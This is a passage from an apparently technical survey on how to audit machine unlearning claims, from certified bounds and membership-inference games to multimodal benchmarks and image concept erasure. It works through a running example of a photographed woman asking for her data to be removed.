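A low bound is much weaker evidence than a high one. For noisy fine-tuning, the auditor found a bound of about zero even when the certified ε was 100,000, which guarantees practically nothing. Either the method forgets far better than its proof shows, or the attack is too weak to detect what remains. To measure how much the test misses, Sarmasarkar and colleagues studied two simple mechanisms that they could analyse mathematically. At a certified ε of 5, their most sensitive test gave lower bounds of about 1.5 for one and 0.3 for the other.

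The main image and text audits also assume δ = 0, while certificates based on Gaussian noise have a positive δ. Strictly speaking, a lower bound at δ = 0 does not contradict such a certificate. But a tiny δ allows only rare failures, so it cannot account for an attack that succeeds on run after run.

The biggest obstacle is access, because the auditor has to run both the training and the unlearning procedure and must know the initial weights and the order of the data. The uncertified methods took 50 calibration runs and 10 test runs each. Noisy fine-tuning took 1,000 calibration runs, 50 for each of the 20 ways to split six batches in half, and then 100 test runs. That is feasible for a small classifier but not for a model that takes months to train. The audit also tests the procedure, not the provider's deployed model, which outsiders must test with queries.

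### A score that gives retraining full marks

Instead of ε, many studies report how well a membership inference attack performs against the unlearned model. No fixed score on this measure indicates perfect forgetting. An attack may label blurry photographs "never seen" regardless of the model's output, and so score above or below chance even against a model retrained without the data, which has forgotten perfectly by definition.

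The first NeurIPS unlearning competition, held at the machine learning conference in 2023, drew attention to the problem of evaluation. Entrants were given a model that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces and had to make it forget some of the photographs. That year, Triantafillou and Kairouz proposed a scoring method that trains a separate attack for every record in the forget set, which is very slow.

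Tu, Hu and Ma (2025) treat evaluation as a game in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (first posted in 2024 as *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*). They split a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set the same size as the forget set. One player trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. The other player, the adversary, receives the unlearned model and some records, and must guess whether the records come from the forget set or the test set. The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "test set" when the records come from the test set and when they come from the forget set, averaged over every possible split. The unlearning score is 1 minus the advantage of the best adversary.

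Averaging over splits makes the score fair. Across the splits, a blurry photograph appears in the forget set as often as in the test set, so any bias the adversary has about blurry photographs cancels out. Retraining uses neither set, so every adversary has an advantage of exactly zero against the retrained model, which gets a score of 1.

Nobody can train a model for every split, so Tu and colleagues propose a shortcut called the SWAP test. The evaluator runs one split, exchanges the forget set and the test set, runs the process again and averages the two results. The exchange is essential because, as they show, an adversary can reach the maximum advantage even against a retrained model when the evaluator uses two overlapping random splits instead.

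On CIFAR-10, retraining scored 0.993 and the best approximate method scored 0.888. A model with no unlearning scored 0.587, and two methods that adjusted only the final layer scored slightly lower. Tu and colleagues attribute the high baseline score partly to the weakness of current attacks. An evaluator should therefore always report the score for the model with no unlearning, since a score of 0.6 would otherwise look like partial success.

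An (ε, δ) certificate also guarantees a score of at least 4(1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1) − 1 in the game. For δ = 0, this minimum falls quickly as ε grows, from 0.90 at ε = 0.1 to 0.08 at ε = 1. Above ε = 1.1 it is negative, so the certificate no longer guarantees anything about the score.

### Why the weights cannot settle the claim

All these definitions compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, by Thudi and colleagues, criticizes that comparison. It points out that different datasets can yield the same weights and describes a practical way to cheat.

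Each training step changes the model by the average of the updates computed from a batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. A provider who wants to avoid unlearning can find each batch in its training log that contained one of the woman's photographs and replace it with a batch without her that produces nearly the same update. The result is a plausible log of training without her data that ends in exactly the weights the provider already had. An inspector who recomputes every step will find only errors small enough to pass as rounding differences between computers. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

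If closeness to a model that retraining could produce were enough, the provider could claim success without changing anything. Thudi and colleagues therefore want auditors to check the unlearning procedure even for certified methods, whose guarantees they accept as rigorous.

The argument defeats any test based only on whether some training run without the data could have produced these weights. It is less effective against (ε, δ)-unlearning, which depends on how often each kind of model appears. Training without the woman's photographs might be able to produce a model with striking confidence on them, but be very unlikely to do so. Thudi and colleagues anticipate this reply and note that a forger could also choose substitute batches with whatever frequencies make the two distributions match. A claimant cannot do this if they must name the reference procedure in advance, including ordinary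 random sampling of batches.

In practice, an auditor still can't tell from a single set of weights which distribution it came from, so the auditor has to examine the unlearning procedure, as Sarmasarkar and colleagues do. Someone also has to show, perhaps with a cryptographic proof, that the provider applied that procedure to the deployed model.

### When training happens in stages

Developers usually train language models in stages, such as general training, then instruction-following, then safety. Many unlearning methods are "local", meaning that they use only gradients from the forget set. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) asked whether a local method could bring two models to the same retrained target if the models had learned the same data in a different order.

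For linear models with more weights than data points, it has been proved that at most one of the two models can be near the target after enough steps of gradient ascent. Each step multiplies any existing difference between them along the directions of the forget data, so the gap between their predictions grows exponentially. After enough steps, the gap is at least c(1 + ρ)^(2t), where t is the number of steps and c and ρ are positive constants.

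The theorem alone is not very alarming, since gradient ascent without a stopping rule will generally drive even a single linear model away from any target. The experiments are more informative because they used short unlearning runs. Yu and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen language models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on the same four datasets in four different orders. They then unlearned the safety data, which had taught the models to refuse harmful requests. The effect of unlearning on school mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points with the training order.

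Models also forgot less of what they had learned last. In the smallest Llama model, gradient ascent reduced the average log-probability of a refusal by 7.9 when the safety data had come first in training, but by only 0.18 when it had come last.

One reply is to give each model its own reference, retrained in the same order without the forget set. This is fairer, but a local method still has no information about the order, so it can't target the right reference. The result does not cover methods that also train on the retain set, methods that prepare for deletion during the original training, or certified methods. It does mean that a provider who tests a local method on a smaller or differently trained model can't assume the test result carries over. An auditor should ask when in training the model learned the forget set.

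### People whose data stays in the model

Retraining may also be the wrong target, because deleting one person's data can expose someone else's. Suppose five people contribute their ages, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and a service publishes the median, 40. The oldest then withdraws. Four people remain, so the service publishes the lower of the two middle values, 30. Although it has retrained perfectly, it has revealed the age of someone who didn't request a deletion.

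Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove a much stronger result in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. They construct a task that an algorithm can perform with differential privacy as long as nobody deletes anything. Once the algorithm must imitate perfect retraining, an attacker who controls a very small number of records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The attacker deletes a few of those records at a time, which changes the task slightly, and combines the updated answers, each of which reveals something new about everyone else's data.

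Their alternative definition protects the people who stay. An algorithm is "k-undeleted-safe" if, for any sequence of up to k deletions, a simulator could imitate all the updated outputs using only the first output and the deleted values. In symbols,

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, yₖ) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, yₖ)),

where D is the dataset and each y is a deleted record. If the simulator can do this, the updates reveal nothing about the remaining people that the attacker could not already have worked out. Cohen and colleagues also give versions for attackers who choose each deletion after seeing the last result.

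A running total meets the definition, because anyone who knows the old total and the deleted number can work out the new total, but the exact median does not. A service that ignores every deletion request also meets it, because its output never changes, so the definition has to accompany a test of forgetting. Cohen and colleagues study medians, sums and similar statistics, so it is not yet clear how often the danger arises in neural networks.

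There is some experimental evidence that it does. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, propose two criteria based on a membership inference attack against each individual record:

- For each unlearned record, the ratio TPR/FPR should be lower after unlearning than before, by a margin that the developer chooses. Ideally, ln(TPR/FPR) would fall below a tiny value such as 0.01.
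- For each retained record, ln(TPR/FPR) should stay within the ε that the developer promised when training the original model with differential privacy.

They tested three approximate methods on image classifiers. In ordinary models, most unlearned records became harder to detect, but a small share became easier. In models trained with differential privacy, every unlearned record became safer. However, at ε = 2 all three methods pushed some retained records over the promised limit. Removing the most exposed records pushed more retained records over it than removing the least exposed did. Earlier research called this the privacy onion effect, in which removing one layer of exposed records leaves another exposed.

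Adding the second criterion to any test of forgetting makes sense for the photographed woman's colleagues, whose pictures stay in the model, but the criterion needs its own error rates. Gu et al. estimated each record's risk from about 250 models trained with the record and 250 without it, and took the highest ratio they found. Across thousands of records, some will exceed the limit by chance. The ideal value for unlearned records is even harder to verify. At a 1% false-positive rate, a limit of 0.01 requires distinguishing a true-positive rate of 1.01% from one of 1%, which would take millions of trained models.

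## What must be tested in a model that answers questions about images?

An auditor checking whether a vision-language model has unlearned a fact can ask about the fact's subject by name or by showing a picture. The model may fail to give the fact when asked one way but still give it when asked the other, so a test that uses only one can pass a model that retains the fact.

### Where a model can hold one fact

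*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of LLaVA, a widely studied family of open models. A connecting layer converts the image encoder's output into the same form as the language model's word inputs, so the language model can process the picture and the question together. To name a woman's employer from her portrait, the model has to recognise her and then recall what it learned about her. If the question contains her name, the model can skip recognising her.

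The extra step lowers accuracy even before any unlearning. The same researchers collected pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, kept only the subjects that each model could name, and asked factual questions about them by picture and by name. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 27.6% by picture and 45.3% by name. Qwen2-VL, which has a newer design, scored 43.3% by picture and 47.6% by name. An auditor therefore needs the original model's scores on both kinds of question. Otherwise a low score on picture questions could look like forgetting when the model was always bad at them.

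Models also differ in how they get from a picture to a fact. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) found that text-only language models start recalling facts in their early layers, while processing the subject's name. Three LLaVA models recognised the subject of a picture only in their middle layers, too late to use the early ones for recall. When the researchers copied the early layers' outputs from the text-only models into the LLaVA models, they closed 35% of the accuracy gap on average, compared with 16% when they copied them to random positions. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised pictures early and used much the same layers whether the subject was named or pictured.

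Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, traced LLaVA differently, by replacing phrases such as "this building" in the question. They found that picture questions depended on layers 1 to 4, while a text-only model with the same language backbone depended on layers 4 to 7. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that LLaVA recalls facts late, so the exact location remains uncertain. Both studies do suggest that LLaVA can retrieve the same fact by different routes, depending on whether it is given a picture or a name.

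A model that has been stopped from recognising the woman's face can therefore still answer questions that give her name. Changing only the layers used to answer name questions may likewise leave it able to answer questions that show her portrait. Only removing the facts themselves would make both kinds of question fail permanently.

### What the main benchmarks test

Most benchmarks use invented people. Researchers fine-tune a model on made-up profiles, have it unlearn some of them and then question it. This way, they know exactly what the model learned and when, without risking any real person's privacy.

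*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) introduces one of the most widely used benchmarks for multimodal unlearning. The model must forget 5%, 10% or 15% of 500 fictitious people with generated faces. Half of the 20,754 questions come with a picture and half are text only, in multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and free-answer formats. A separate test set changes the pose in each portrait and rewords the questions to check whether forgetting extends beyond the exact training examples. Questions about the remaining profiles and 153 real celebrities test whether unlearning has damaged other knowledge.

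Which approach scored better depended on the answer format. Methods that unlearned from text alone did best on free-form answers and fill-in-the-blank questions, while methods that also used images did best on multiple-choice questions with images. UMU-Bench extends MLLMU-Bench by checking more closely whether a model forgets consistently across image and text inputs. According to *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026), it pairs image questions with text-only ones to expose knowledge that disappears from one and persists in the other.

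CLEAR, by Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024), contains 200 fictitious authors, 3,770 captioned pictures and 4,000 text questions. It is especially useful for acceptance testing because it comes with a reference model trained only on the retain set, the authors a model should still know after unlearning. On a forget score from 0 to 1, where lower means less remaining knowledge, the original model scored 0.35 before unlearning and the reference model scored 0.19. Four methods reduced the forget score to 0.00, but their scores on the retain set were also 0.00. DPO, which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" answers, came closest to the reference model, at 0.22.

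The results are less encouraging on another CLEAR measure, which compares how strongly the unlearned model and the reference favour true answers over false ones, with 1.00 for a perfect match. The model scored 0.85 before unlearning, and none of the eleven methods improved on that. However, *MMUnlearner* (2025) found that CLEAR's generated pictures of the same person do not look consistent enough, which makes the benchmark's results unstable.

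*Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a narrower benchmark, FIUBench, which pairs 400 synthetic faces with invented health records, criminal histories and other private facts. The model should forget these facts but still describe what is visible, such as someone's hair, because the user already has the picture. That limit is sensible for most privacy requests. But the paper leaves text-only unlearning out of its definition, so a good FIUBench score would not show whether typing a person's name still brings up their health record. FIUBench also includes membership inference and attempts to extract the private facts, which test whether a model that refuses to answer has forgotten anything.

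Other benchmarks cover things besides private profiles:

- MMUBench covers 20 real-world concepts, including public figures and cartoon characters, with at least 50 pictures of each.
- PEBench links fictitious people to events. A tester can check whether making the model forget a person also damages what it knows about the event, or the reverse.
- CoVUBench concerns copyrighted visual concepts, according to *CUSE* (2026).
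- IDUnlearn-Bench tests whether a person stays recoverable after unlearning. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) introduced it to check whether someone can work backwards from separate observations to an identity.

Tests should check whether the model can identify the photographed woman from a description of her. It might refuse to say where she works, yet give her name when someone describes her job, her town and her red glasses.

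### Does forgetting carry over between pictures and names?

*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), measures cross-modal transfer in both directions with the UNLINK-VL benchmark. It uses 250 real people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models could recognise from either a name or a picture, which reduces the risk of counting something a model never knew as forgotten. The researchers unlearned each subject through text alone or through text with a picture, then tested it both with text alone and with text and a different picture. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B after NPO, a gentler variant of gradient ascent that removed more knowledge than the other three methods.

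| Unlearning data | Correct when asked by name | Correct when asked by picture |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Text only | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| Text with pictures | 62.9% | 45.2% |

After text-only unlearning, an auditor would see accuracy fall by 35 points when asking by name but by less than 12 when using pictures. For all four methods, unlearning with pictures carried over to questions asked by name better than text-only unlearning did to questions asked with pictures.

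Whether unlearning transfers better from text to images or from images to text can vary. For harmful requests, *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearning through text carried over to images better than the reverse. An auditor therefore can't infer the results for one kind of input from tests of the other.

Unlearning through both text and pictures does not guarantee a better result either. On CLEAR, training the model to say "I don't know" gave a slightly better forget score with both (0.33) than with pictures alone (0.35) or text alone (0.39). DPO did better with pictures alone (0.23) than with both (0.28).

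UNLINK-VL also includes reworded questions and two-step questions, which ask for something connected to a fact instead of the fact itself. An auditor might ask which country contains the town where the woman was born. In the NPO model that had unlearned with pictures, accuracy on picture questions fell by 45% of its original value for direct questions, 32% for reworded ones and 24% for two-step ones. Direct questions alone would have made the forgetting look almost twice as thorough as the two-step questions did.

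### When only some facts have to go

Many people who ask for deletion will want the model to forget only certain facts. The photographed woman might want it to forget her illness but still know that she is an architect. Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) test such requests in *PPU-Bench*, which has 24,334 questions about 500 real public figures. Depending on the test, the model must forget everything about some of the people, only the sensitive facts about each person, or a set of facts chosen separately for each person. Three language models chose these sets by taking each person's point of view and voting, which is only a rough substitute for asking the person.

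The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's multiple-choice accuracy on the facts to be forgotten, before and after unlearning with GD, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set.

| What the model must forget | Asked by picture | Asked by name |
|---|---|---|
| Everything about 30% of the people | 60.4% → 14.0% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
| Sensitive facts about each person | 65.3% → 34.8% | 60.2% → 31.2% |
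| Individually selected facts | 62.5% → 58.9% | 57.5% → 52.7% |

When GD had to remove everything about a person, the model apparently stopped connecting the face with the facts, which stayed fully available when the question used the person's name. When it had to remove only sensitive facts, both scores fell, probably because the model still had to answer other questions about the same pictures and so could not succeed by ignoring the faces. But its score on a general test of visual ability also fell, from 90.1% to 84.2%.

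Accuracy on individually selected facts barely changed. Guang and colleagues then added a training term that makes each fact to be forgotten less likely than the facts to be kept about the same person. This reduced accuracy on the selected facts to 23.5% by picture and 32.3% by name, while accuracy on the kept facts stayed within about a percentage point of its original level. Partial forgetting is therefore at least partly achievable. Before accepting a claim of partial forgetting, an auditor needs to test both the facts to be forgotten and the facts to be kept about the same person, because questions about other people can't show whether the model forgot the selected facts and kept the rest.

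### GEMMU: new pictures, real knowledge and separate tuning

In October 2026, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* introduced GEMMU, a benchmark intended to correct three problems in earlier ones: testing on the examples used for unlearning, relying on invented knowledge, and giving every method the same settings. It covers 139 real-world concepts (people, landmarks, car brands and fruits). For each concept, a method uses five pictures for unlearning, and the tester keeps ten others for testing. The test questions are reworded versions of the training questions. The same split applies to the concepts that the model should keep.

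The split between training examples and new ones matters more for pictures than for text. A name is spelled the same way every time, but two photographs of a person can differ in angle, lighting and background. A model can learn to fail on five particular photographs and still recognise the person in a sixth. In GEMMU, the difference between results on training examples and on new ones was much larger for picture questions than for text questions.

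The researchers tested nine methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Five are variants of gradient ascent: plain gradient ascent, GD, KL Min, LLMU and NPO. The other four work as follows:

- IDK trains the model to answer "I don't know".
- SCRUB pushes the model's answers away from those of a frozen copy on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set.
- RMU pushes the model's activations for the forget set towards a random pattern at one layer.
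- MANU removes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

The table shows multiple-choice accuracy on new examples for Qwen3-VL-8B and five of the methods.

| Method | Forget set, by picture | Forget set, by name | Retain set, by picture | Retain set, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.82% | 86.32% | 86.69% | 85.25% |
| RMU | 2.48% | 83.91% | 84.34% | 85.28% |
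| SCRUB | 3.07% | 41.22% | 84.11% | 87.04% |
| GD | 13.91% | 31.10% | 56.70% | 68.09% |
| MANU | 49.65% | 35.62% | 76.31% | 65.08% |
| IDK | 65.17% | 86.38% | 53.84% | 90.43% |

RMU shows most clearly why both kinds of question are necessary. It looks almost perfect when tested only with pictures, since the model gets just 2.48% of the forget set right and keeps nearly all its accuracy on the retain set. But the model still gets 83.91% right when the questions use names, so it has kept the facts and lost only their connection to the picture.

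The 2.48% score is suspiciously low. GEMMU's published examples have four answer options, so a model that knew nothing about the subject would score about 25% by guessing. A score this far below chance means that the model either avoids the right answer or fails to give a usable one. A criterion that set a minimum score would reject this result even without the text questions.

Averaging the two forget-set scores would hide the problem. RMU and MANU both average 43%, but the RMU model answers almost every name question as well as before, while the MANU model has lost much of its accuracy on both kinds of question.

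The answer format can hide just as much of what a model still knows. After unlearning with IDK, accuracy on name questions stayed at 86% in multiple choice but fell from 78% to 39% when the model had to fill in blanks. The overlap between its free answers and the correct ones fell from 59% to 14%. The model had learned to say that it didn't know, but it could still pick the right answer from a list.

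No method solved the task on either model. GD removed the most knowledge across both kinds of question, but it lowered accuracy on retained pictures by 30 points on Qwen3-VL-8B. SCRUB preserved the retained knowledge, but much of the forget set could still be retrieved by name. All the experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so they did not test how the methods perform when every weight can change. On UNLINK-VL, changing every weight produced more forgetting than LoRA but lowered accuracy on related subjects by another 5 to 9 points.

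### Why the learning rate can change the winner

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, can change which unlearning method looks better. GEMMU compared two methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B: RMU, and KL Min, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's answers on the retain set. It scored each by subtracting forget-set accuracy from retain-set accuracy. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU won clearly and KL Min seemed to do nothing. At 0.00005, KL Min won by a wide margin. A benchmark that used the same rate for both methods could have ranked either one first, depending on the rate.

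GEMMU instead tunes each method's settings separately, using only the training examples so that the test pictures cannot influence the choice. Even with this tuning, results did not carry over well between models. KL Min reduced picture accuracy on the forget set by 45% of its original value on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but by only 2.4% on Qwen3-VL-8B.

A method's name is therefore poor evidence for a provider's claim. A good published score for KL Min shows what one group achieved on one model with one set of settings. The auditor has to test the provider's own unlearned model, and the provider should not see the test pictures or questions while tuning it.

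### Why knowledge from pre-training is harder to remove

Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge general collection of data. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter stage with a narrower purpose. MLLMU-Bench, CLEAR, FIUBench, UMU-Bench and PEBench all use fine-tuning to add invented facts to a model, but if a member of the public finds that a model has information about them, the model may well have learned it in pre-training.

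GEMMU compared unlearning of real and invented subjects. It matched real faces with CLEAR's invented authors, and real landmarks with invented ones taught to the models by fine-tuning. When the unlearning method NPO was applied with identical settings, both models' accuracy on the invented subjects collapsed within the first pass through the data, while their accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. The difference was smaller when averaged across eight methods, partly because some of them removed almost no knowledge and others severely damaged the model.

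They also offer a mathematical explanation, in terms of how much other knowledge the model must lose in order to forget something. If fine-tuning added the knowledge, reversing that fine-tuning removes it and returns the model to its earlier state, so forgetting need not cost anything. For knowledge from pre-training, the argument has three steps:

1. The model's score on the unwanted concept can fall only so fast as its weights change, so a large fall requires moving the weights at least a certain distance.
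2. Moving the weights may improve other knowledge a little, in proportion to the distance, but it also does damage that grows with the square of the distance.
3. If the required distance is long enough, the damage must exceed the improvement, so the model loses some knowledge it should have kept.

Under these assumptions, doubling the required fall in the score at least quadruples the minimum loss.

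The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is open to doubt. This step assumes that moving the weights in any direction harms other knowledge, even a direction that affects only the unwanted concept. This nearly assumes that the knowledge is entangled, which is what the argument was supposed to explain. The paper calls the assumption strong and presents the result as conditional. The experiments are better evidence, although the models may also have learned the real and invented subjects to different degrees.

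Removing invented people from a fine-tuned model is therefore only weak evidence that a provider can remove a real person from a pre-trained one. Such a test is more relevant if the woman's pictures were used in fine-tuning, for example because a company trained its assistant on a staff directory. Invented people are also useful for checking record removal, because repeating a short fine-tuning run without some of them takes little compute and produces a retrained model for comparison.

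### What a criterion should cover

These results give an acceptance criterion for knowledge removal a minimum list of questions. The table applies it to the photographed woman.

| What to include | Example | What the auditor could otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures | Portraits and snapshots that the provider did not use for unlearning | The model fails only on the pictures it trained on |
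| Both kinds of input | Her employer, asked once by name and once by picture | The model no longer knows her face but still has the facts |
| Several answer formats | Multiple choice, blanks and free answers | The model says "I don't know" but picks the right option |
| Indirect questions | Rewordings, two-step questions, and a description that asks for her name | The model blocks only the obvious question |
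| Related subjects to keep | Her colleagues and her town, or, for a partial request, other facts about her | The model has lost knowledge that it should have kept |

The auditor should first ask the original model the same questions and drop any facts it did not know, since a later failure to answer those is not evidence of unlearning. PPU-Bench and UNLINK-VL both screen their questions or subjects in this way. The comparison questions about strangers should come in the same formats, because they show how a model answers in each format when it does not know the person, including how often it can guess the person's job from their clothes.

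Testing two kinds of input in three formats produces six scores for the forget set and six for the retain set. The criterion should set a limit for each score and require the model to meet every limit, because a very low score on pictures cannot make up for a high one on names.

Separate scores require many more questions. The earlier example criterion had 1,000 questions about the woman and a tolerance of 2 percentage points. Splitting those questions across six scores leaves about 167 for each. If the model guesses among four options, the margin of error on 167 independent questions is between 6 and 7 points, which is too wide to check a 2-point tolerance. Narrowing it to 2 points takes about 1,800 questions per score. Few people have that many distinct facts to ask about, and rewordings of one question are not independent. For a single person, the auditor may therefore have to accept a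 wider tolerance or a higher error rate.

Even a test with full coverage is reliable only if the scoring is sound and the test data is fully separate from the training data. The auditor would also have to repeat the test when later deletion requests change the model.

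## What must be tested in a model that generates images, audio or video?

The auditor of an image generator has to judge pictures instead of answers. If the photographed woman asks a company to stop its generator from producing her likeness, the auditor tests whether users can still get a picture of her. The same test applies to an artist's style, a cartoon character or a type of content such as nudity. Researchers call this kind of removal "concept erasure".

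### What concept erasure changes

A diffusion model's cross-attention layers let the words of the prompt influence the picture at each step of generation. Many erasure methods edit these layers so that the target's name leads to something else. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) describes three of them. To erase cats, ESD redirects "cat" to a blank, UCE to "animal" and MACE to "sky". A fourth method, AC, trains the model until its output for "cat" is indistinguishable from its output for "animal". Because all four methods start from a name, the model may still draw a cat when a prompt describes one without naming it.

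Other methods intervene only while the model is running and leave its weights unchanged. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) includes five of these among the twelve methods in its testing library. Such methods can support a claim of output suppression, but not of knowledge removal.

### What to measure

Early benchmarks used very few prompts. UnlearnCanvas, a 2024 dataset of pictures in different artistic styles, tested the erasure of styles and objects with one prompt per concept, according to *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024). *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* uses 16,000 prompts for each of 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten pieces of intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, and three kinds of unsafe content. For each concept, 10,000 of the prompts are ordinary English, 5,000 are translations into five other languages,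 and 1,000 are deliberate attacks.

Moon and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. Four of their measurements matter most for acceptance:

- **Target:** the share of pictures in which a detector finds the erased concept.
- **Neighbours:** how often the model can still draw things related to the target, using 100 related words for each concept.
- **Rest of the prompt:** how often the other objects in a prompt still appear when the prompt also includes the target.
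- **Image quality:** the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. Lower is better.

The table gives averages across the four categories of concept, except that the third column leaves out unsafe content.

| Method | Target | Neighbours | Rest of the prompt | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.9% | 59.2% | 56.4% | 13.2 |
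| RECELER | 8.6% | 31.6% | 49.7% | 15.2 |
| ESD | 14.3% | 26.0% | 54.8% | 14.5 |
| MACE | 14.8% | 30.6% | 56.6% | 15.3 |
| SA | 17.3% | 13.1% | 50.8% | 32.6 |
| SLD | 22.8% | 50.2% | 56.9% | 16.6 |
| UCE | 25.0% | 53.5% | 57.7% | 13.8 |
| AC | 30.1% | 52.8% | 60.1% | 14.2 |

RECELER removed the most but nearly halved the model's ability to draw related things. UCE did little damage but left the target in a quarter of the pictures. The damage can extend surprisingly far. After the researchers erased Pikachu, the yellow Pokémon character, they asked each model for ten pictures of a banana. The original model had succeeded eight times, the ESD model succeeded twice and the RECELER model once. The MACE model drew some bananas in the wrong colour.

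Results vary widely between targets, which an average would not show. UCE reduced erased celebrities to 0.1% of pictures, but unsafe content only fell from 64.7% to 60.3%. Results also vary with the language of the prompt. After AC erased celebrities, they appeared in 2.2% of pictures from English prompts and 12.8% from translated ones. An acceptance criterion should therefore set a limit for the particular concept in the claim and require tests in every language the service supports.

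The choice of prompts can distort FID. In *EMMA*, applying ESD improved the model's FID on celebrity prompts from 130 to 84. The reference photographs were everyday scenes, so the improvement may only mean that ordinary pictures had replaced celebrity portraits. Moon and colleagues avoid this by calculating FID on prompts unrelated to the target.

### Describing the target without naming it

*EMMA* covers 206 concepts, more than the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*. They consist of 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. *EMMA* applies 13 measurements to five erasure methods. Its most useful addition is a set of prompts that describe the target without naming it. The table shows how often the detector found the target object before and after erasure with MACE.

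| Prompt | Original model | After MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Object's name | 94.3% | 1.4% |
| Short description | 70.7% | 23.6% |
| Long description | 76.8% | 29.5% |

Testing by name alone would suggest near-perfect erasure, although a detailed description still produced the object almost 30% of the time.

Descriptions don't work as a test for every target. Given a short description of a celebrity, the original model produced a recognisable likeness only 4% of the time, so a low score after erasure isn't evidence that the erasure worked. As with factual questions, the auditor should drop any prompts that the original model failed. People should also check the descriptions. Wei and colleagues gave four raters a sample, with five possible answers for each description. The raters chose the right concept for more than 90% of the descriptions overall, but for only 80% of those about art styles.

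A private individual like the photographed woman is harder still to describe in words. Some generators accept a photograph in the prompt, but a model can draw her from that photograph without any memory of her. A fairer test would also supply a stranger's photograph and check whether the model produces a better likeness of the woman than of the stranger, especially from angles that the photographs don't show.

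*EMMA* also separates damage to similar concepts from damage to random ones. The original model could draw both similar and random objects in about 94% of pictures. After MACE erased an object, the model could still draw random other objects in 91.6% of pictures, but similar ones in only 79.4%. A retain set made up of random subjects would make the damage look smaller than it was. The retain set for the woman should include people who look like her.

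Erasure can also shift the model's defaults. After ESD erased a concept of any of the five types, the model was more likely to draw men when a prompt mentioned only "a person". An acceptance criterion could limit such changes.

One response is to erase a concept using many descriptions instead of one keyword. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) reports that this improved a score for celebrity erasure by roughly 50% and made erased concepts much harder to recover. If a provider uses this method, the auditor needs descriptions that the provider did not use for the erasure, just as testing a vision-language model requires new pictures.

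### What the newest benchmarks still leave out

The *eval-unlearn* library, released in September 2026, evaluates its twelve methods with the same nine measurements and publishes a leaderboard for erasing nudity. This makes the methods easier to compare, but it isn't yet a suitable basis for an acceptance decision.

Mansi and colleagues measure erasure mainly with a set of prompts called I2P, which Moon and colleagues had already found too mild. The original model produced unsafe content for 33.9% of I2P prompts, compared with 64.7% of Moon and colleagues' own prompts. A model can therefore get a low score on I2P partly because the prompts seldom ask for anything unsafe. Mansi and colleagues also include three kinds of deliberate attack, which should be more demanding.

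Another problem is that many of the tests use old models. The library's standard model is Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, and the library does not yet support newer versions. *EMMA* and the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* also use early versions of Stable Diffusion. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), which introduces a new erasure method, uses the newer SDXL-Turbo, but its main benchmark covers only four concepts: nudity, Van Gogh, churches and parachutes. None of these tests shows how well erasure works in the generator that a company has deployed.

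### How detector errors limit the threshold

Nobody can look at every picture in a test with thousands of prompts, so researchers use automatic detectors, which make two kinds of mistake. A false positive reports the target in a picture that doesn't show it, and a miss overlooks a target that is there. If p is the true share of pictures showing the target, f the false-positive rate and m the miss rate, the detector will flag a share

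q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Rearranging gives the true share:

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f).

Suppose an auditor generates 1,000 pictures to see whether the photographed woman still appears. The face detector has a false-positive rate of 10% and misses 20% of her real likenesses. It flags 120 pictures, or 12%. The corrected rate is

p = (0.12 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 0.029, or 2.9%.

About 29 of the pictures show her. The detector correctly flagged about 23 of those and wrongly flagged about 97 others. Even a model that never drew her would have failed an acceptance limit of 5% on flagged pictures, because the detector would still have flagged about 10%.

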